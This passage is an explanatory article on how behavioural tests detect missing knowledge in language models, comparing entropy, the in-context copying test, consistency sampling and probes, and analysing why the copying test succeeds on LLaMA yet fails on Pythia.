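# Why behavioural uncertainty tests work on some language model families and fail on others

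## What behavioural uncertainty tests measure and how they are scored

A behavioural uncertainty test uses a language model's outputs, or the probabilities the model assigns to them, to infer whether the model lacks the knowledge needed to answer a question. Language models' false answers tend to read as fluently as their true ones. A score that rises when knowledge is missing would let a system decline to answer, consult a source or pass the question to a person. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. Some work on one group of models and fail on another, and researchers only partly understand why.

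### Next-token prediction and entropy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce an answer, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different answer each time.

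Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a model puts 0.5 on one token, 0.25 on another and 0.125 on each of two more, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally probable tokens would give 2 bits, the maximum for four options. With 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, and with all the probability on one token it is zero. Computing entropy takes only a single run of the model, so a more elaborate test is worth running only if it performs better.

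### Missing knowledge and open continuations

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, whatever the cause. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two different causes. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in ..." has essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several lacks knowledge. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more information could remove it. The text "Vänern is ..." has many acceptable continuations, and uncertainty about which one comes next is aleatoric, meaning that it remains however much the model has learned.

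The two can look identical numerically. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model continues the longer text with "Sweden" at 0.5, "Finland" at 0.25, and "Norway" and "Europe" at 0.125 each, and the shorter text with "a" at 0.5, "the" at 0.25, and "located" and "among" at 0.125 each. Both distributions have an entropy of 1.75 bits. A better-informed model would move nearly all its probability to "Sweden" for the longer text, but its distribution for the shorter text would stay much the same.

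*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a neater pair of examples: a coin flip, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili gives even odds in both cases. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but they can't find out how the coin will land before it is flipped.

Statistics has a formula for the split, provided that one can consult many plausible versions of a model, each with its own parameters θ:

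H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction for output y given input x. The next term is the average entropy of the individual versions, which counts as aleatoric. The last is the mutual information between output and parameters, which measures how far the versions disagree and counts as epistemic. If one version gives "head" a probability of 1 and an equally plausible version does the same for "tail", the average is an even split with 1 bit of entropy. Neither version has any entropy of its own, so the whole bit is epistemic. For the coin, both versions predict an even split, so the whole bit is aleatoric. This method needs a collection of trained models, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) notes that training even one large language model is prohibitively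 expensive. Behavioural tests try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, at least roughly, using a single model.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a learner sees one feature but separate cleanly when it sees a second, so that uncertainty which looked irreducible disappears. For a language model, the prompt supplies this information. A few sentences of context before "Vänern is ..." might leave only one sensible continuation. Which kind of uncertainty is present therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

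Many scores show high uncertainty both when a model doesn't know the answer and when a question has several good answers. If a question has N equally good answers, a perfectly informed model gives each a probability of 1/N, so the uncertainty of any one answer is log N. For example, if a model is asked to name a desert animal and is equally likely to name any of eight, its answer has an uncertainty of 3 bits, even though the model lacks no relevant knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 scores on five models, using 539 questions with a single right answer and reworded versions with several. On average over the models, all 16 scores were worse at identifying bad answers to the reworded questions, although 4 scores improved slightly on one model and 7 on another. On vague questions, the measured uncertainty was instead too low, because the models settled on one interpretation and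 answered it consistently.

### Three kinds of test, and probes

The in-context copying test, which Ahdritz and colleagues introduced as the In-Context Learning Test (ICLT), puts a candidate answer in the prompt, repeats the question and measures how readily the model copies the candidate. A model that lacks the relevant fact should copy it, while a model that knows many continuations are reasonable should still spread its probability across them. This fits the point in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) that well-chosen examples in the prompt can reduce epistemic uncertainty.

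Consistency sampling draws several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. Better versions, such as semantic entropy, group answers by meaning before measuring disagreement, so that "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer.

In self-evaluation, the tester asks the model how likely its own answer is to be right. The model may write a number in its reply, or the tester may show it the answer and read the probability it assigns to the token "True".

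None of the three uses the model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations, using labelled examples of certain and uncertain cases. Probes can detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's behaviour. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's sampled answers agree on a wrong result, while its internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. But a probe needs labels and access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface rarely give. It may also work less well on data unlike its training data. When *U-Space* (2026) fitted five supervised detectors on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark and applied them unchanged to others, strong results often failed to carry over. A behavioural test needs no such training, so it is tempting to apply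 one that worked on a familiar model to a new one.

### Model families

A model family is a set of models that share an architecture, tokenizer, training corpus and training recipe, and differ mainly in size. Research on copying repeatedly uses two families, LLaMA and Pythia. Meta's LLaMA models range from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI built to study how models develop, range from 70 million to 12 billion. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then uses instructions, preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Models that share a name can differ in whether they have had post-training, as with Llama 2, which Meta released in both forms.

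Comparing two sizes within a family changes roughly one thing. Comparing two families changes many at once:

- the architecture, meaning how the network arranges its layers and attention
- the tokenizer, which fixes how text splits into tokens and which special tokens exist
- the corpus
- deduplication, that is, whether the developers removed repeated documents from the corpus
- the number of tokens the model saw in training
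- the size of the model
- the recipe, from learning rates to whatever post-training followed

If a test succeeds on LLaMA 7B and fails on a Pythia model of about the same size, model size does not explain the difference. Six other candidate explanations remain, and they may act together.

### Ranking and calibration

A detector can be good in two separate ways. It can rank answers well, giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, or it can be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it rates at 70 per cent are right.

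The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones. Here are six answers with the confidence an imaginary detector gave each.

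| Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | yes |
| B | 0.97 | yes |
| C | 0.96 | no |
| D | 0.95 | yes |
| E | 0.93 | no |
| F | 0.90 | no |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine right-wrong pairs. A and B each score higher than all three wrong answers, so six pairs are ordered correctly. D, the third right answer, scores above E and F but below C. The detector therefore orders eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.89. It is poorly calibrated, though, because its average confidence is 0.95 and only half the answers are right. A detector that gave every answer 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but have an AUROC of 0.5, since every pair would tie.

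Miscalibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. With some labelled answers, one can fit a curve that maps raw scores to realistic probabilities. A curve that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it cannot improve a bad ranking.

Real scores can also do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scores on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. It measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On Qwen3-4B, the probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.858 but a calibration error of 0.535. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average entropy of the answer's tokens had a calibration error of only 0.055 but a weak AUROC of 0.590, so choosing between the two by calibration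 would have meant picking the worse detector.

An AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. Most studies of consistency and self-evaluation label answers by whether they are correct. Ahdritz and colleagues work with running text, which has no answer key, so they use a larger model as the reference. If the small model's prediction for a token is uncertain and the large model's is nearly certain, they label the uncertainty epistemic. If both predictions are uncertain, they label it aleatoric. Some labels are wrong because the large model also lacks some knowledge. An AUROC of 0.7 on this task can't be compared directly with one of 0.8 on quiz questions.

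### What it means for a test to break

An AUROC near 0.5 is the clearest sign that a test doesn't work. Small departures from 0.5 can be due to chance. With a thousand positive and a thousand negative cases, a detector that can't tell them apart will usually score within about 0.025 of 0.5. A score of 0.54 on such a sample is probably not due to chance, but the test is still hardly better than guessing for deciding which answers to trust.

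A test also fails if it adds nothing to the model's plain entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the entropies of small and large models rise and fall together, so the small model's own entropy already predicts the label to some extent. To remove most of that advantage, they compared only tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. In that band, with LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B supplying the labels, plain entropy scored 0.56 and the copying test 0.71. On Pythia, the copying test scored 0.53 to 0.54, no better than plain entropy. Yet a linear probe on the activations of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0.87 on the same kind of task. The probe had the advantage of training on labels, but Pythia's activations evidently carry information that the copying test does not detect.

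The remaining way a test can fail is that its scores become nearly constant. Suppose that a model gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong, and that its sampled answers agree completely on all but ten of the wrong ones. Disagreement catches those ten errors but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among the other 90 questions. The AUROC is still 0.6, which looks like weak skill across all 100. Ou and colleagues' results appear to include an extreme case. On a set of programming problems, a score based on the maximum token probability had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 for Qwen3-4B, with no variation between resamples, and its other figures match those of a detector that outputs 0.5 every time. Its calibration error was nonetheless among the lowest for that model and task.

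Studies disagree about how much the choice of model matters. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined twelve models that handle images as well as text, and concluded that family and size have limited effect on ranking, because AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across models. However, its comparison of models averages over benchmarks and several methods, which can hide a method that does well on one model and fails on another. In Ou and colleagues' results, the probability of "True" test scored 0.858 on Qwen3-4B but 0.487 on Llama-3.2-3B, while semantic entropy rose from 0.753 to 0.814. A user who picked the better of these two tests on the Qwen model and then used it on the Llama model would have had a detector no better than guessing.

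## The in-context copying test, which works on LLaMA and fails on Pythia

Ahdritz and colleagues presented the in-context copying test at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, in a paper that also reports that the test fails on Pythia. They traced part of its success on LLaMA to the special token that marks the start of a document, but they did not find out why Pythia behaves differently.

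### How the test works

The test assumes that a model will copy a sentence's ending from its prompt if it has learned that such a sentence has only one right ending. If the prompt already contains "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", even a model that was unsure of the country should predict "Sweden" after a second "Vänern is the largest lake in". After "Sweden has beautiful landscapes", a second "Sweden has beautiful" could still end in "lakes" or "cities", so the prediction should stay spread over several words.

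For a text x that breaks off just before the token of interest, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on x and take the k most probable next tokens, t₁ to tₖ, as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build the prompt "separator, x, tᵢ, separator, x". The separator is a special token that marks a boundary between documents.
3. Run the model on each of these prompts and compute the entropy of its next-token distribution.
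4. Keep the smallest of the k entropies as the score.

With M for the model's next-token distribution and s for the separator, this is

score(x) = minᵢ H[M(s x tᵢ s x)]

A low score means at least one hint made the model nearly certain, which counts as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In a post about the paper, Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate the steps with made-up probabilities for the Vänern sentence. The last column of the table adds the entropies calculated from those probabilities.

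| Prompt | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Hint "Sweden" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Hint "Norway" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Hint "Europe" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.57 |

The score is 0.57 bits. The model follows a wrong hint as readily as a right one, so the test can suggest that the model lacks knowledge but can't supply that knowledge. The hint "Europe" has almost no effect and does not change the minimum. For "Sweden has beautiful", a hint might shift the probabilities of three continuations from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy would stay near 1.5 bits, so the test would classify the uncertainty as aleatoric.

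The score doesn't measure whether the model repeated the hint. If "Norway" in the prompt led the model to give "Sweden" a probability of 0.95, the entropy would still fall. Ahdritz and colleagues considered scores that use more information, such as weighting each hint by its original probability. They chose the plain minimum because the results depended little on what the hint contained.

Their experiments with the hint partly support this. The standard version scored an AUROC of 0.68. Letting the model extend each candidate to the end of the sentence raised this to 0.70, and inserting irrelevant text between the hint and the repeated passage lowered it to 0.64. Using only the most probable candidate gave 0.65, the top five 0.67 and the top twenty 0.68. Since each candidate requires another run of the model, a user could stop at five with little loss in AUROC.

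The theory doesn't fully explain the results of one variant. With ten random tokens as hints, the test still scored 0.61, while plain entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on LLaMA 7B. A random token is hardly ever a plausible missing fact, so part of the signal must come from how the model responds to a repeated passage, whatever the hint.

### A synthetic task with a marker bit

Before turning to real text, Ahdritz and colleagues checked whether a transformer, the type of network behind LLaMA and Pythia, can learn to copy selectively. They made up questions that were strings of bits and gave each question a one-bit answer. The first bit marked the type of question, and the remaining bits identified the specific question. For questions that began with 0, they drew the answer at random once and then kept it fixed, so that a model could memorise it. For those that began with 1, they drew a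 new random answer each time the question appeared.

They trained a model of about 100 million parameters on prompts that showed several answered questions and then a target question. Sometimes the target was also among the answered questions, which gave the model a chance to copy. When tested on new questions without a hint, the model gave roughly even odds on both fixed and resampled questions. That is the best possible prediction, since it could not have memorised the answer to a new fixed question and nobody can predict the answer to a resampled one. When the prompt contained the same question with an answer, the model moved towards that answer on fixed questions, whether or not it was correct, but its odds stayed about even on resampled questions.

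The experiment shows that a model can learn selective copying when conditions strongly favour it. A single bit marked the type of each question. The training prompts also repeated questions, and copying helped on only one of the two types. In ordinary text, a model has to infer from the wording whether a sentence has one ending or many. How often a passage is repeated in training, with the same ending or a different one, depends on the corpus.

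### Labels from a larger model

For real text, the labels come from the larger model of the same family. Ahdritz and colleagues ran both models over the text and kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy fell in a given band, usually 2 to 3 bits. They labelled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and aleatoric if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discarded the rest. For example, if the small model's entropy is 2.4 bits, the token is epistemic if the large model's entropy is 0.1 bits, aleatoric if it is 2.35 bits, and discarded if it is 1.2 bits.

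They then balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token. Almost any model is uncertain about what follows a full stop, so a detector could score well just by identifying full stops. If 900 aleatoric tokens and 100 epistemic ones follow a full stop, they randomly remove 800 of the aleatoric ones.

Memorised text would make the labels unreliable, because a large model that has memorised an article makes confident predictions even for words that nobody could otherwise have predicted. The dataset therefore consists of Wikipedia articles created between the end of LLaMA's training data and June 2023. It contains 71,586 articles, with 2,900 set aside for testing.

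These rules separate the classes cleanly but make the task easier than the one a user would face. On LLaMA 7B, with labels from LLaMA 65B, discarding the intermediate tokens raised the score of a small neural network trained as a probe from 0.85 to 0.93. All the copying results come from the version that discards these tokens.

Balancing, by contrast, leaves the AUROC meaningful but hides how rare epistemic tokens are in running text. Suppose a detector correctly classifies about 67 per cent of each class, and 50 of every 1,000 eligible tokens are epistemic. It would flag about 34 of those 50 and about 314 of the other 950, so only about one flag in ten would be right. Ahdritz and colleagues considered their classifiers not yet practical on realistic, unbalanced text.

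### Results on LLaMA

The copying test beat plain entropy in every LLaMA comparison that Ahdritz and colleagues reported. The figures are AUROCs on the Wikipedia test set.

| Small model | Labelling model | Entropy band (bits) | Plain entropy | Copying test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 30B | 3–4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 65B | 2–3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 65B | 3–4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
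| 30B | 65B | 2–3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test beat plain entropy by 0.12 to 0.19. That is a meaningful gain for a method with no training, and it held for two labelling models and two entropy bands. The test still fell far short of linear probes on the same model's activations, which scored 0.93 to 0.94.

With LLaMA 30B as the small model, the gain shrank to 0.06. The two models have learned much the same things, so the epistemic class consists of whatever LLaMA 65B has learned and LLaMA 30B has not, which may be obscure or memorised. Larger models may also respond differently to hints. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that when a worked example resembled the test question but carried a wrong label, smaller models tended to repeat that label, while larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in pretraining. But Ahdritz and colleagues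 cite earlier work in which larger models were better at adopting new information from the prompt. A single pairing can't show which of these effects explains the smaller gain.

Ahdritz and colleagues also found that many individual errors occurred where the large model itself lacked knowledge. In one example, a biography breaks off in the middle of the subject's dates. The next token is a matter of fact, but LLaMA 30B can't predict it confidently, so it is labelled aleatoric. LLaMA 7B copies the hint, which is scored as a mistake. The error is arguably in the label, which suggests that 0.71 somewhat understates how well the test works on LLaMA. Other errors don't have this explanation. In an article about a 1924 state election in Anhalt, LLaMA 30B predicted the next token confidently, but the hints did not make LLaMA 7B's prediction sharp enough to count as epistemic.

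### Results on Pythia

For Pythia, Ahdritz and colleagues used three small models, labels from Pythia 12B, and the 2-to-3-bit band. They ran the test on the new Wikipedia articles and on held-out text from the Pile, the English text collection EleutherAI used to train Pythia.

| Text | Small model | Tokens | Plain entropy | Copying test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 70M | 1,025 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
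| Wikipedia | 410M | 1,927 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia | 1B | 2,314 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pile | 70M | 1,574 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Pile | 410M | 1,042 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Pile | 1.4B | 1,250 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On Wikipedia, the test did worse than plain entropy for the two smallest models and no better for the third.

The Pile results are a little less uniform. The test appears to gain 0.07 on the 70M model, but its accuracy was 51 per cent, against 56 for plain entropy, so the two measures disagree. On the 410M model it scored 0.61, the same as on LLaMA 30B, but plain entropy scored 0.59. With about a thousand tokens, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. On the largest model the test scored below plain entropy. Pythia was trained on the Pile, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the test's failure on Wikipedia.

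The test fails on Pythia because, as Ahdritz and colleagues found, the models tend to repeat their context verbatim whatever the prompt, on both datasets and at every size. If a model gives the hint a probability of 0.99 and some other token 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A model that does this for both facts and open continuations gets nearly the same score for both. Taking the minimum entropy across hints makes this worse, because copying a single hint is enough to produce a low score.

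Low scores alone would not ruin the AUROC, which depends only on their order, but on Pythia that order carried almost no information either.

Entropy should fall somewhat whenever text repeats. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared loops that a language model falls into by itself with loops triggered by repeated text in the prompt. Entropy ended up low in both, and in the prompted loops it dropped sharply after the second repetition. The copying test measures entropy partway through a second copy, so it works only if the model's general tendency to continue a repeated passage is weak enough at that point for the type of uncertainty to still affect the entropy.

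### Probes on the same labels

Probes on Pythia 1.4B could predict Pythia 12B's labels on the Wikipedia articles, so the test is unlikely to have failed because those labels were too poor for any detector to predict. The linear probe that Ahdritz and colleagues trained on a middle layer scored 0.87, a linear probe on the final layer scored 0.86, and a probe with its own hidden layer scored 0.91. Plain entropy scored 0.59 on the same tokens.

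The probes also worked on text unlike their training data, though less well. The final-layer linear probe, trained on Wikipedia and applied without retraining, scored 0.80 on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 0.75 on computer code and 0.68 on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament.

A third method falls between the probes and the behavioural tests. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained only the small model's last layer to bring its predictions closer to the large model's, then used the entropy of the new predictions. This scored 0.75 on Pythia. Some of the relevant information is therefore close enough to the output for a modest adjustment to expose it, but the copying test misses it.

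None of this proves that Pythia represents its own ignorance. A probe learns from labels and can use anything that predicts the large model's confidence, such as what sort of word comes next. Probes on Pythia's first layer did fairly well, and Ahdritz and colleagues treat that performance as a loose upper bound on what such shallow cues can achieve. The copying test can't learn these cues, so a score well below 0.87 would not be surprising, but 0.54 is lower than this limitation alone would suggest.

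It is also unclear which model the probes used. Ahdritz and colleagues describe their Pythia 1.4B as having 16 layers in one place and 17 in another, but *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 layers for the 1B model and 24 for the 1.4B. The probes may therefore have run on the 1B model, on which the copying test scored 0.54 on Wikipedia. If so, both results concern the same network and can be compared more directly.

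### What happens when the separator is missing

The best clue to the cause came from LLaMA. Its tokenizer has two boundary tokens, one for the beginning of a document (BOS) and one for the end (EOS). In the standard test, a BOS token precedes each copy of the text. Ahdritz and colleagues varied this, using LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B to supply the labels.

| Boundary tokens in the prompt | AUROC |
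|---|---|
| BOS | 0.68 |
| BOS and EOS | 0.67 |
| EOS only | 0.62 |
| None | 0.56 |

For the same pair of models and the same band, the paper's main results give 0.71, while this series gives 0.68. Differences of about 0.03 therefore deserve little weight, and adding EOS to BOS evidently changes nothing. Replacing BOS with EOS lowers the score by about 0.06. Without any boundary token the test scores 0.56, the same as plain entropy on this pair, so it no longer has any advantage over plain entropy.

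No other change to the prompt hurt the test as much, not even random hints. The words in the prompt were the same in all four conditions. A test that depends this much on a formatting token measures something more fragile than its rationale suggests, and an implementation that silently drops the token would make the test fail on the models it was designed for.

Pythia's tokenizer marks the end of a text but has no separate token for the beginning. Ahdritz and colleagues suspect that this difference in pretraining affects how the two families learn from context. LLaMA's results suggest that it isn't the only reason the test fails on Pythia. With only EOS as the separator, the arrangement closest to Pythia's, LLaMA still scored 0.62, above its own baseline and all three Pythia results on Wikipedia. The comparison is loose, because Pythia's single token is its normal boundary marker, whereas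 EOS without a following BOS is presumably unusual in LLaMA's training data. The experiment also varied the separator only on LLaMA, so it doesn't show whether a different marker would help Pythia.

### Document boundaries in pretraining

A boundary token can matter this much because of how developers prepare training text. Models train on sequences of a fixed length (2,048 tokens for Pythia, as Biderman and colleagues report). Documents vary in length, so the software typically packs several into one sequence, with separators between them. A training sequence therefore often contains the end of one document, a separator and the start of an unrelated document. Ahdritz and colleagues put a separator between the two copies in their test to imitate this arrangement.

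Packing may explain why the separator helps. Within a single document, a long passage that has begun to repeat word for word usually keeps repeating, as in a song's chorus or a legal notice. A model that has learned this should copy any hint, whether the missing word is a fact or a matter of taste. After a separator, the earlier text is normally irrelevant, which makes copying less likely and lets the type of uncertainty affect the result. If this is right, removing the separator would make LLaMA copy indiscriminately, as Pythia does. The AUROC of 0.56 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the score would also fail if LLaMA had stopped responding to hints altogether. The entropies would show which happened.

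The same reasoning makes the test's failure on Pythia harder to explain. Pythia's end-of-text token also separated unrelated documents in training, so it should weaken copying too. Pythia's corpus may have contained so many duplicated documents that a familiar opening, even after a separator, was good evidence of another copy. Ahdritz and colleagues did not test this.

A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which by default reaches across a separator. The model may learn to use the separator as a signal, but the token doesn't block access to the text before it. Some developers do block attention between documents packed into the same sequence. A model trained this way gets no practice in copying from a previous document, so there is little reason to expect it to behave like LLaMA across a separator.

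The other complication is that many transformers direct a large share of their attention to the start of the sequence, largely regardless of which token is there. In LLaMA the first token is normally BOS, so a second BOS in mid-prompt may disturb the distribution of attention as well as mark a boundary. That would fit the finding that BOS has a larger effect than EOS. Keeping the opening BOS and removing only the one between the two copies would help separate these effects.

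### Other differences between the two comparisons

The contrast between LLaMA and Pythia was never a controlled experiment, and boundary tokens are only one of the things that differ.

| | LLaMA | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Small models in the copying test | 7B, 30B | 70M, 410M, 1B or 1.4B |
| Labelling models | 30B, 65B | 12B |
| Training text | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages | 300 billion tokens from the Pile |
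| Deduplication | in several parts of the corpus | only in a separate set of models |
| Boundary tokens | beginning and end | end only |

The most obvious problem with comparing the two families is model size. The largest Pythia model with a reported score has 1.4B parameters, at most a fifth as many as the smallest LLaMA model. Pythia also comes in a 6.9B version, close in size to LLaMA 7B, but no score is reported for it.

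It isn't clear in which direction model size should affect the result. *ICLEval* (2024) tested models from 1.1 to 65 billion parameters on tasks that included exact copying from the prompt. Larger models were often better at learning from context, though some smaller ones matched them. If small models were weak copiers, the Pythia models should have responded too little to the hints, but they responded too much.

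Small models look worse, however, at copying only when they should, which is a separate ability from copying itself. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* suggests this with its finding that smaller models more often repeat a wrong label. *From Loops to Oops* also points this way. It treats repeated sequences and hallucinations as behaviours that models fall back on when uncertain, and finds that more advanced models shift from simpler fallbacks to more complex ones. Its experiments included both Pythia and later Llama models.

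On this evidence, model size could well explain part of the failure. However, Ahdritz and colleagues report verbatim repetition at every Pythia size, and results on the copying test did not improve between 70M and 1.4B. Running the test on Pythia 6.9B would be far more informative than either argument.

The labelling model is a less likely cause of the failure. Pythia 12B is smaller than LLaMA 30B and was trained on much less text, so it must lack more facts and mislabel more tokens. The probes' high scores show that the labels are predictable, but they could depend less on missing knowledge than LLaMA's labels do. This would affect the copying test more than a trained probe. A stronger model from another family could supply better labels. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the two models needn't share a vocabulary, although they used pairs that do because it was easier.

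The training data for LLaMA and Pythia differ in amount and kind. According to *LLaMA* (2023), about 67 per cent of LLaMA's text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and the developers removed duplicate lines from it. *Dolma* (2024), which compares how developers prepared several training corpora, adds that they removed identical files from the computer code and removed books that overlapped by more than 90 per cent. The models trained once on most of the text and about twice on Wikipedia and the books.

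EleutherAI trained two versions of every Pythia model, according to Biderman and colleagues. It trained the standard version on the Pile and the other, whose name ends in "-deduped", on a copy with near-duplicates removed, which left 207 billion tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues use names like "Pythia 1.4B", which refer to the standard versions in this naming scheme, but they don't explicitly state the version in their description of the models or the instructions for their code. If they used the standard models, the family that over-copied was also the one with more duplicated training text. Running the same test on the deduplicated versions would directly check whether duplication contributes to the over-copying, because the size, architecture and tokenizer would stay the same.

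Ahdritz and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that they planned to try the method on a wider range of models and find out when it fails. No such study seems to have appeared by late 2026, and nobody else seems to have published a rerun on a newer family. The published copying results cover only the original LLaMA and Pythia, so it remains an open question whether the test works even on Llama 2. Their code supports Llama 2, and linear probes scored 0.90 on both its base and chat versions, so post-training had not removed the information from the activations.

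## When copying a hint is evidence of ignorance

The copying test treats a model's tendency to follow a hint as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proves that this inference is sound for a well-calibrated model trained on pairs of independent answers to the same question. The paper compares the model to a student in an exam, who can improve a guess by glancing at a neighbour's answer but gains nothing from it if they already know the material. If a model relies on one answer exactly as much as that answer helps it predict another, the degree of reliance measures what the model doesn't know.

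LLaMA and Pythia had no such training, so the proof doesn't cover them. But it indicates what their training text would have to be like for the copying test to work.

### What single answers leave out

Johnson and colleagues call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the average of the true probabilities over all the questions it treats alike. Such a model can still lack knowledge. In their example, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to tell coins biased towards heads from coins equally biased towards tails. With one toss per coin, about half the tosses come up heads in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the data.

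*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version. A model assigns every X-ray in a group a 50 per cent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell which are which. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors always agree on the clear scans, while all four combinations of yes and no are equally common on the ambiguous ones.

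### The covariance identity

The same reasoning works for any set of answers. Let P(y | X) be the true probability that question X receives answer y, and let E be the average over the questions that the model can't tell apart. A calibrated model's prediction for a single answer is

m(y) = E[P(y | X)]

Two independent answers to the same question have a joint probability of P(y | X) × P(y′ | X). A model that is calibrated on pairs predicts the average of this product:

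J(y, y′) = E[P(y | X) P(y′ | X)]

Subtracting the product of the two single predictions leaves a covariance:

J(y, y′) − m(y) m(y′) = Cov[P(y | X), P(y′ | X)]

The right side measures how much the true probabilities vary among questions that look the same to the model. It is zero for every pair of answers only if all those questions have the same answer distribution, in which case the model's prediction is exactly right.

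For a fair coin, the probability of two heads is 0.25, which equals 0.5 × 0.5, so the covariance between the tosses is zero. Now suppose that half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. If a coin is picked at random and tossed twice, the probability of two heads is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, and the covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. After one head, the predicted probability of heads on the second toss should rise from 0.5 to 0.82, because the first toss is evidence about which kind of coin it is.

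Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it correctly gives both the average of these true probabilities and their covariance. Their main theorem is that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated on pairs. One direction follows from the identity. For the other, adding the product of the single predictions to the covariance recovers the joint prediction, so each predictor of one kind corresponds to exactly one of the other kind.

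The theorem matters because developers can't observe the true probabilities, and so can't train a model directly on their covariance, but they can collect pairs of answers. The ordinary training objective already rewards better-calibrated predictions of those pairs, and this requires no assumption about the form of the true distribution. By contrast, the members of an ensemble of separately trained models may all miss the same pattern and agree on a wrong prediction.

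Two scores follow from the theorem. Write p₁(y) for the probability of answer y without a hint, and p₂(y | y) for its probability once the model has seen y as the first answer:

V(y) = p₁(y) × [p₂(y | y) − p₁(y)]

C(y) = p₁(y) / p₂(y | y)

For the biased coins, the epistemic variance V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16 and the confidence score C is about 0.61. For fair coins, V is 0 and C is 1. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that the true process would never give is at most the average of 1 − C.

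Both scores compare predictions before and after the hint. The copying test of Ahdritz and colleagues uses only the prediction after the hint, which also has low entropy when the model could already predict the answer without it. They exclude those cases by testing only tokens with an initial entropy in a set range, for example 2 to 3 bits. Without such a filter, the test would classify facts the model has learned as missing.

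### Experiments with images, digits and paths

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs. More than 50 people assigned each photograph to one of ten classes. Johnson and colleagues trained networks on two randomly chosen labels per photograph to predict what share of people chose each class, then checked whether the estimated variance matched the squared error of the predictions.

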